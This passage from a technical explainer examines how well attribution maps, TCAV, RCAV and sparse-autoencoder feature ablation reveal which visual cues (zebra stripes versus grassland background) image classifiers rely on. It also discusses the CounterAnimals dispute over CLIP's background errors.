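BAM shows only which of two things matters more. *XAI-Units* (2025) uses artificial data and models for which the correct attribution is known, much as the formula for the contrast network above is known. Brandt, Strisciuglio and colleagues (2027) also aim for exact answers in their benchmark, *BEAM*. Exact answers make mistakes easy to identify, but they come from simpler settings than a photograph of a zebra in long grass.

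### When nobody suspects the cue

In most of these tests, the researchers know which cue to look for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Michael Muelly and others examined the harder case, where the user doesn't already suspect a flaw. They trained networks to rely on artificial flaws in the images and found that the explanation methods they tested were ineffective at revealing them, especially when the flaw was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Attribution maps could also suggest that a network relied on a flaw it didn't use.

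Horse portraits often have blurred backgrounds because photographers use a shallow depth of field. If the zebra photographs in a collection were sharp throughout, a network could separate the two animals by the blur. A heat map might then highlight the background, and the viewer would probably think the network was using the paddock. Heat maps are difficult to interpret even with only two candidate cues. In a caption experiment described in "Testing for the concept of stripes inside the network", people who saw saliency maps were right 52 per cent of the time.

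Blair Bilodeau, Natasha Jaques and others proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2024) that some methods can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a network behaves. The theorems cover methods, such as integrated gradients, that are both complete, as defined above, and linear. In a linear method, if one network's output is the sum of two others' outputs, its credits are the sums of their credits. The theorems also require the network to come from a reasonably varied family, a condition that neural networks easily meet.

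An example shows how completeness can mislead. Let *c* be the strength of the stripes, from 0 for a plain coat to 1 for the full pattern. In network A, the zebra margin is 10*c*. In network B, it rises linearly from 0 at *c* = 0 to 14 at *c* = 0.5, then falls linearly to 10 at *c* = 1. Measured from the plain coat, integrated gradients gives the stripes a credit of 10 in both networks. But if *c* drops from 1 to 0.9, the margin falls to 9 in network A and rises to 10.8 in network B.

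The theorems show that a method can fail in this way, but not that it fails on every photograph. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the network repeatedly to answer it. For example, an experimenter can fade the stripes and record how the margin changes.

### The dispute over CounterAnimals

CounterAnimals is a set of animal photographs that Qizhou Wang, Yong Lin and others published in 2024 to test CLIP. It covers 45 classes and divides their photographs by setting into a common set, such as polar bears on snow, and an uncommon set, such as polar bears on grass. According to *SwordBench* (2026), CLIP did reasonably well on the common set but significantly worse on the uncommon one, and Wang and colleagues concluded that CLIP relies partly on the background.

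Agarwal and colleagues call the two sets easy and hard. They argue that lower accuracy need not be due to the background. Flamingos, for example, tend to have different poses in the two sets. The researchers developed an attribution method called Cluster-based Concept Importance (CCI) to find the cause of each error.

#### How the method works

CCI groups the square patches of the photograph by the similarity of the activations CLIP computes for them, so a zebra's flank might form one group and the grass another. It then blocks one group at a time, at every layer, so that the rest of the network can't use information from those patches. It doesn't cover parts of the picture with the black squares that mislead CNNs.

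The heat for group *k* is the fall in similarity between the image and the text label, as a share of the falls for all groups:

$$w_k = \frac{s - s_k}{\sum_j (s - s_j)}$$

Here *s* is the original similarity and $s_k$ is the similarity with group *k* blocked. All the patches in a group get the same heat, so this kind of map can't separate the effect of a flank's stripes from the effect of its colour.

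Agarwal and colleagues tested the maps with deletion and insertion scores. For deletion, they replaced the hottest pixels with random noise, about 0.5 per cent of the image at a time, until they had changed roughly half of it. A good map should make accuracy fall quickly, which gives a small area under the curve. For insertion, they started from a blank image and revealed the hottest pixels first, so a larger area is better. These are the scores on ImageNet for maps of the correct label, using CLIP's first answer:

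| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| CCI | 0.181 | 0.418 |
| Grad-ECLIP, a gradient method for CLIP | 0.246 | 0.384 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.342 | 0.268 |
| Raw attention | 0.383 | 0.249 |

CCI was clearly the best of these methods at finding regions that affect accuracy. But a method that marked the whole animal might also do well, whichever of the animal's cues the network used. The noise itself can also lower accuracy, because it makes the image unlike any in the training data.

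#### What counted as a background error

CLIP ViT-B/16 misclassified 32.1 per cent of the easy photographs and 46.6 per cent of the hard ones. For each error, Agarwal and colleagues made a CCI map for the wrong label CLIP had chosen. They then used an automatically traced mask of the foreground to check whether the heat overlapped more with the foreground or the background. By this test, the background drove only 6.23 per cent of errors on the easy set and 7.26 per cent on the hard set. Most errors were confusions between animals that look alike, such as a jaguar and a cheetah.

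These percentages must be shares of the errors rather than of all the photographs, because the corresponding figure for look-alikes, 60.4 per cent, is larger than either error rate. Background-driven errors therefore rise from about 2.0 per cent of the photographs in the easy set to 3.4 per cent in the hard set. If the maps are right, this increase of about 70 per cent accounts for only about a tenth of the 14.5-point gap between the sets.

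Heat maps can detect a new background that misleads CLIP, but not the loss of a familiar one that helped it. For example, CLIP may misclassify a polar bear on grass because the snow that usually supports the label "polar bear" is missing. Missing snow can't be highlighted, so the heat for the wrong label may fall entirely on the bear.

An error can also result from both the animals' resemblance and the background. Suppose CLIP's score for ptarmigan is 1 higher than its score for prairie chicken when the bird is on snow, and 1 lower when the same bird is on grass. The bird may supply most of the evidence for both labels, and so most of the heat, but the background determines which label scores higher. A weak background effect matters most for animals that look alike, because their scores are close.

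The masks also make background errors rarer. Agarwal and colleagues asked the tracing program for "foreground objects" as well as the named animal, so that distracting objects such as a bucket would count as foreground. An error caused by the bucket would be a background error if the background were defined as everything outside the labelled animal. The tracing seems accurate, with an average overlap of 0.93 (1 is a perfect match) on ImageNet photographs that have reference outlines.

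COVAR, the study's own set of edited images, offers a check on the method. When the background was changed, the maps attributed 15.6 per cent of errors to the background, up from 6.7 per cent on CounterAnimals as a whole, so the measure responds in the right direction. But CLIP mislabelled 47.8 per cent of these images, about 24 percentage points more than the originals. Roughly half of the errors therefore appeared only after the edit, and the maps attributed less than a third as many to the background. Damage from the image generator may explain some of the difference, but the rest suggests that the method misses many errors caused by a change of background.

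#### Removing the background instead

In *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) used masks without heat maps. They separated each photograph into objects, replaced everything around an object with grey, enlarged the object and classified the result. This improved accuracy on all the datasets they tested, including CounterAnimals.

The improvement is evidence that the surroundings had been hurting the classifier's performance, but enlarging the animal probably helped as well. In one version of the test, the researchers also used the correct label to choose among the masks. This gives an upper bound on performance, as does taking the best of 324 crops in ImageNet-Hard, and the researchers present it as a way to find the source of errors rather than as a practical classifier.

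*Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) describes a more controlled use of the CounterAnimals photographs. It pairs animals that look alike, such as the ptarmigan and the prairie chicken, and trains a classifier with one only on snow and the other only on grass. The test includes photographs of each animal on the other background. A classifier that has learned to use the background will fail on these, and no heat map is needed to interpret the result. The photographs may still differ in pose or distance, so an experimenter could change only the background of each hard photograph and record how much the margin between the correct label and the wrong label CLIP chose changes.

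## Testing for the concept of stripes inside the network

A heatmap that highlights a zebra's flank can't show which of the cues there the network used. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) avoided this problem by using separate pictures of stripes. Their method, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), records how these pictures affect a network's internal activations, then tests whether the same kind of change raises the zebra logit.

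### From striped pictures to a score

The experimenter collects pictures of striped things, such as fabrics and painted walls, and a set of random photographs. The network processes each picture up to a chosen layer, where its activations form a long list of numbers, *a*. A linear classifier then learns a flat boundary between the striped pictures and the random ones. The *concept activation vector*, or CAV, is the direction perpendicular to that boundary, pointing towards the striped side. For some concepts, Kim and colleagues needed only 30 pictures.

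If the boundary also separates new pictures correctly, stripes are readable from that layer, but the network may not use them. The next step is therefore to measure how the zebra logit *z* responds when the activations of a zebra photograph *x* move slightly along the CAV, *v*:

$$S(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{z(a(x) + \epsilon v) - z(a(x))}{\epsilon} = \nabla z(a(x)) \cdot v$$

This is the photograph's *sensitivity* to the concept. It is positive if a small step towards stripes raises the zebra logit. The TCAV score is the fraction of zebra photographs, *X*, with a positive sensitivity:

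$$\text{TCAV} = \frac{|\{x \in X : S(x) > 0\}|}{|X|}$$

Any two sets of pictures produce some CAV, even if both are random. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure with new random photographs, typically 500 times, and use a t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5.

### Stripes against dots and zigzags

Kim and colleagues applied the method to GoogLeNet and Inception V3, two CNNs trained on ImageNet. For zebras, they used *relative* CAVs, replacing the random photographs with pictures of related concepts. The striped CAV separated striped pictures from dotted and zigzagged ones.

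Among the CAVs that passed the significance test, stripes always had the highest score for zebras. Dots also scored high at one of GoogLeNet's middle layers, but that result failed the test. Stripes influenced the score in the earlier layers, whereas some concepts for other classes had a stronger influence near the output.

These results compare stripes with other patterns but not with grassland. Suppose a network's zebra logit is S + 9G, where S is the strength of the stripes and G the strength of the grassland. More stripes would raise the logit on every photograph, while dots and zigzags would not change it. Stripes would therefore rank first among the patterns, even though grassland has nine times the weight.

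The scores also don't reliably show how strong a concept's effect is at each layer. The last step of a ResNet-50 is a weighted sum, so the sensitivity there is the same for every photograph, $w_{\text{zebra}} \cdot v$, and the score has to be 0 or 1 whatever the concept. Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, point out that scores become more extreme towards the output for this reason. A score of 1 near the output therefore doesn't necessarily mean a stronger effect than a score of 0.8 in an earlier layer.

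### A direction for grassland

To compare coat and background, an experimenter also needs a grassland CAV. An obvious way to get one is to separate pictures of empty savanna from other outdoor scenes without animals. Replacing the zebra logit in the formula with the zebra margin also helps, because grass that raises the zebra and sorrel logits equally doesn't distinguish the two animals.

The grassland pictures must not contain stripes. Suppose a layer represents stripes and grass along two perpendicular directions, and the zebra margin rises by 0.5 for each unit of stripes but doesn't change with grass. If some of the grassland pictures show zebras in the distance, the grassland CAV might be 0.6 of the stripe direction plus 0.8 of the grass direction. Its sensitivity is then 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 on every photograph, so grassland gets a perfect score even though grass has no effect on the margin.

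Concepts can also get mixed when they occur together in the training data. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, call this *entanglement*. They trained networks on drawings of shapes with different colours and textures. When every combination was equally likely, the CAVs for red and for triangles showed no positive association. When only triangles could be red, the two CAVs were slightly similar. When red and triangles always occurred together, the CAVs were nearly the same.

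The researchers then tested the class "striped triangles" on the network trained with images in which only triangles could be red. Red had a high TCAV score, although colour was irrelevant to the label. The network correctly classified all 2,374 test images that contained striped triangles, so it probably didn't need red. Colour may still have had a small effect on the logit. A grassland CAV could get a high score in the same way, because most photographs of zebras also show savanna.

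The CAV for red also pointed away from blue and green, because a shape could have only one colour. A grassland CAV may likewise point away from stables and fences. A positive sensitivity could then mean that the classifier associates grassland with zebras, or that it associates stables and fences with horses. The same two explanations apply when the margin falls after a paddock replaces savanna.

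The four versions of each animal in the crossed test are better examples for fitting the CAVs. The experimenter can fit a grassland CAV to the savanna and paddock versions, with equal numbers of striped and plain animals on each side, and a stripes CAV to the striped and plain versions, with equal numbers of savanna and paddock settings on each side. This removes the association between stripes and grass from the examples, but the network may still represent them together. To check, the experimenter can measure the cosine of the angle between the two CAVs, as Nicolson and colleagues did for red and triangles. If it is near 1, the test can't separate the cues.

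### Captions of known reliability

Kim and colleagues also tried TCAV on networks for which they had an independent estimate of what mattered to the classification. They took photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and wrote a word at the bottom of each. In one version of the training set, the word always matched the class. In others, they replaced some of the correct captions, for example 30 per cent, with a random word such as "rabbit". They trained four networks, each on a version with a different rate of wrong captions.

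A network could learn to use the picture, the caption or both. To find out which, the researchers tested its accuracy on photographs without captions. They made one CAV from pictures of each class and another from captions surrounded by shuffled pixels, then compared the TCAV scores with the accuracies.

The networks recognised cabs well without captions, however reliable the captions had been in training. The picture concept scored higher than the caption concept in every case. For cucumbers, the networks relied on the picture in some cases and on the caption in others. As the training captions became less reliable, accuracy without captions and the score for the picture concept both increased. Kim and colleagues present these comparisons for cabs and cucumbers, but not for zebras.

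The agreement is encouraging, but the accuracy test is only a rough guide to which cue mattered more, because it shows whether the picture is sufficient without a caption. A network like the "either" classifier could pass that test and still get most of its logit from the caption when there was one. Photographs of a cab captioned "cucumber" would have put the two cues in conflict.

The researchers then asked 50 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to judge the same thing from saliency maps, a kind of attribution map. Each person saw maps from one network, trained with either entirely reliable or entirely unreliable captions. The six tasks covered the three classes and two kinds of map, one made with integrated gradients. In each task, the person looked at four photographs with their maps, rated the importance of the picture and the caption out of ten, and gave a confidence rating.

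The maps conveyed the more important cue 52 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Participants were about as likely to be highly confident when they were wrong as when they were right. The two kinds of map never both conveyed the right answer in the same case.

This is good evidence that people can't reliably read such maps, but it isn't a fair comparison of the two methods. TCAV started with examples of both concepts and produced a number for each, while the participants had to estimate two totals by eye. Adding up the heat inside and outside the caption might have given better answers from the same maps.

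### Small effects with high scores

The TCAV score counts only the sign of each sensitivity. In this invented example, an experimenter tests 100 zebra photographs with two CAVs:

| Concept | Positive sensitivities | Negative sensitivities | TCAV score | Mean sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes | 95 photographs at +0.02 | 5 at −0.02 | 0.95 | 0.018 |
| Grassland | 80 photographs at +0.50 | 20 at −0.10 | 0.80 | 0.38 |

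Stripes have the higher score, but the mean sensitivity to grassland is about 21 times the mean sensitivity to stripes. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that one could use a measure that includes the size of the sensitivities. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (Brown and Kvinge, 2022) uses the mean sensitivity and calls it the magnitude TCAV score.

The mean gives the effect of one unit of movement along the CAV, so it doesn't measure reliance either, because the two cues may not move the activations equally far. Suppose that replacing a plain coat with stripes moves them 50 units along the striped CAV, while replacing a paddock with savanna moves them 2 units along the grassland CAV. If the sensitivities stay constant, the effects are 50 × 0.018 = 0.9 for the coat and 2 × 0.38 = 0.76 for the background, which puts stripes ahead again. An experimenter can measure these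 distances on the pictures from the crossed test, but the sensitivities probably won't stay constant over 50 units.

### Larger steps and stricter tests

Pfau and colleagues replaced the tiny step with a real one. Their method, Robust Concept Activation Vectors (RCAV), moves the activations a distance α along the CAV, runs the rest of the network and records the change in the class probability, *p*:

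$$s(x) = p(a(x) + \alpha v) - p(a(x))$$

In the main experiments, α was 10. To check the results, the researchers filled pictures of clothing with textures such as spirals and zigzags, then mixed in a little of another texture and measured how the prediction changed. Given two pictures, RCAV correctly identified the more sensitive one 64 per cent of the time and TCAV 53 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. For changes of contrast in images of lymph node tissue, the figures were 92 per cent for RCAV and 45 per cent for TCAV.

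The weaker result for textures matters more here, since stripes are a texture. Using a CAV means assuming that adding a texture moves every picture's activations in roughly the same direction. At four layers of the clothing network, the best single direction reproduced at most 44 per cent of the change in activations, by Pfau and colleagues' measure. For changes in image contrast, the best figure was 84 per cent.

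For zebras, it would be better to record the margin than the probability. A zebra photograph already contains stripes, so TCAV and RCAV both measure the effect of adding more. A network may barely respond to extra stripes and still fail without any, so the direction of the step also matters. Stepping backwards along the CAV would be closer to removing the coat pattern.

Pfau and colleagues also found that TCAV's significance test is too lenient. They tested two pairs that should be unrelated, texture with great white sharks and colour with aprons, and the t-test found a significant effect at every layer they tried. They replaced the t-test with a *permutation test*, which shuffles the concept labels of the example pictures, fits new CAVs and counts how often these give a score as extreme as the real one. With this test, RCAV found no significant effects after correction for multiple tests.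 The researchers acknowledge that the true answer is unknown for both pairs, so calling the TCAV results false positives is an assumption, though a reasonable one.

With this many runs, an average score only slightly above 0.5 can pass the t-test. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error after 500 runs is about 0.009, so an average of 0.53 counts as significant. Repetition also doesn't correct for oddities in the striped pictures if every run uses the same ones. If they are mostly fabrics, the score may reflect cloth rather than stripes in every run.

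When Pfau and colleagues repeated the zebra experiment, every result was significant under the t-test. So although the dotted result failed that test in the original experiment, this is weak evidence that the other results are sound. Those results leave open whether GoogLeNet uses zigzags to recognise zebras.

### Layers, positions and repeated runs

The choice of layer can change the conclusion. Nicolson and colleagues could distinguish striped pictures with over 96 per cent accuracy at every layer they tested in a ResNet-50. Near the output, stripes positively influenced "tiger" and "leopard", while tests at earlier layers suggested no effect. Leopards are spotted, so the CAV near the output may represent bold coat patterns in general.

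They measured how common such disagreements are with a score that is 1 when the influence has the same direction in every layer and 0 when the layers are evenly split. Over six ImageNet classes and 16 concepts, the score averaged 0.868, but it was 0.5 or lower in 14 per cent of cases. They also proved that CAVs in different layers can have exactly the same effect only if the part of the network between them has an unusual mathematical form. They recommend testing several layers rather than assuming that one represents the whole network.

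A CAV can also depend on where the concept appears in the frame. In experiments with pictures that had stripes only in the middle or only at the edges, the CAV was concentrated in the matching part of the activation grid. Savanna photographs usually have grass at the bottom and sky at the top, so a grassland CAV could represent "grass at the bottom". Using close-ups of grass that fill the frame should reduce this problem. Flipping the examples may also help, as it did for CAVs of dark borders in a test on photographs of skin lesions.

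The same test showed how much the comparison images matter. Nicolson and colleagues replaced the random images with images that experts had labelled as lacking the concept. The CAVs for regular and irregular blood vessels then became similar to each other, probably because both used the same comparison images. They concluded that these CAVs didn't represent the concepts they were named after.

Even with the layer and the striped pictures fixed, a new set of random photographs gives a different CAV. Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, studied this for zebras with striped, dotted and zigzagged CAVs. With ten times as many random photographs, the variance of a CAV falls to about a tenth, but the variance of the TCAV score often stopped falling. A tiny change in the CAV can flip the sign of a zebra photograph's sensitivity if it is close to zero,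 and each flip changes the number of photographs counted as positive by one. They recommend dividing the random photographs among several runs and averaging the scores.

Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, instead recommend using all the pictures for one CAV and replacing the yes-or-no votes with graded ones. One version of their score is

$$\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} \Phi\!\left(\frac{S(x)}{\tau(x)}\right)$$

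Here τ(*x*) estimates how much the sensitivity would vary if the experimenter drew new example pictures. Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and is 0.5 at zero, so a photograph whose sensitivity is much smaller in magnitude than the noise counts as about half a vote. Under the statistical model, which assumes normally distributed errors, this version gives the probability that the true sensitivity is positive. Another version has the same average as the multi-run method and no greater variance.

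If τ is 0.02 for every photograph in the invented example, each positive sensitivity to stripes counts as 0.84 of a vote and each negative one as 0.16. The score for stripes falls from 0.95 to 0.81, while grassland stays at 0.80. With 16 times as many example pictures, τ would fall to about 0.005 and the score for stripes would return to 0.95. The graded score therefore measures confidence in the sign of the sensitivity and still doesn't reflect grassland's much larger effect.

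Graded votes also cannot correct a CAV that points in the wrong direction. Schnoor and colleagues tested attributes of birds, some of which are more common in certain species. A CAV made by pooling all the birds could give quite different results from one based on comparisons within each species. The balanced grassland CAV described earlier likewise compares savanna with paddocks for animals of the same kind.

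All these methods assume the example pictures are sound. Brown and Kvinge showed that small, deliberate changes to striped pictures can make stripes appear unimportant for recognizing zebras, even in networks other than the one used to design the changes. An experimenter who downloads concept pictures should therefore know where they came from.

### Switching features off

TCAV can test only the concepts an experimenter thinks of. A *sparse autoencoder* finds candidate directions without concept pictures. It is a network trained to rebuild another network's activations from a few entries in a large list:

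$$a \approx b + \sum_k c_k d_k$$

Each $d_k$ is a fixed direction, each $c_k$ is zero or positive, and *b* is a constant. For any one image, nearly all the $c_k$ are zero. Researchers call the entries *features* and name them by looking at the images that activate them most. To switch off feature *k*, they can subtract its contribution and let the rest of the network run as usual. The effect on the zebra margin *M* is

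$$\Delta_k = M(a) - M(a - c_k d_k)$$

Unlike a forward step along a CAV, this removes something the network has already detected.

*Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives examples with birds. A classifier correctly labelled a tropical kingbird, which has a yellow chest. When the researchers suppressed a "yellow feathers" feature, the label changed to gray kingbird, a similar species with a grey chest. Suppressing a feature for black necklace markings changed another label from Canada warbler to Wilson's warbler, which lacks them. The equivalent test for a zebra would suppress a stripe feature and check whether the label changes to "sorrel". Examples like these show that a feature can determine a label, but not how often this happens.

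*Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) describes a method that could be used to find and remove background features. It divides the training photographs by whether they contain an unwanted cue, selects the features that are clearly more active when the cue is present, and sets them to zero. With ordinary photographs of zebras and horses, the method would select stripe features along with grass features, because most of the savanna photographs contain zebras. Using photographs of empty savannas and paddocks, or the balanced pictures from the crossed test, would avoid this. The method's main scores are overall accuracy and accuracy on the worst-performing group, which here might be zebras in paddocks or horses on savanna.

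A stripe may also activate many features. *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that removing the 50 most important features of a standard autoencoder lowered accuracy at recognising actions in video from 19.1 to 16.3 per cent, while removing 50 random ones made almost no difference. With an autoencoder trained differently, removing only ten features cut accuracy from 20.2 to 10.9 per cent. So if switching off one stripe feature barely affects the margin, the network may still be using others, such as separate features for broad and narrow stripes.

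The features found can depend on the autoencoder as well as the network. *ClasSAE* (2026) cites doubts about whether the decomposition is well defined, and proposes an autoencoder that separates features exclusive to one class from shared ones. Removing only the features exclusive to zebras might leave the stripe features in place, since tigers probably activate them too. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) checks directly whether a feature depends on the autoencoder. It trains a second autoencoder from a different random start, finds the matching feature and compares the effects of removing each. Because one feature may split into several, it also tries combinations of up to eight.

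The name given to a feature needs to be checked against the image. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) blurs the patch where a feature is most active, and a random patch for comparison. It also suppresses the feature directly. For a supposed stripe feature, painting the zebra's coat grey is a more precise edit than blurring. If the feature stays active on the grey coat, it probably responds to the animal's outline or the grass around it.

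Once the features pass such checks, an experimenter can repeat the crossed test inside the network by switching off the stripe features, the grass features, both or neither. This avoids the seams and painted fur of an edited image, but the altered activations may be unlike any the network normally produces. In the invented crossed test, replacing the stripes on savanna with a plain coat lowered the margin from 8 to −1. If switching off the stripe features lowers it only to 5, those features account for 3 of the 9 points. The other 6 could come from stripe features the experimenter missed, or from evidence for "horse" that the plain coat added.
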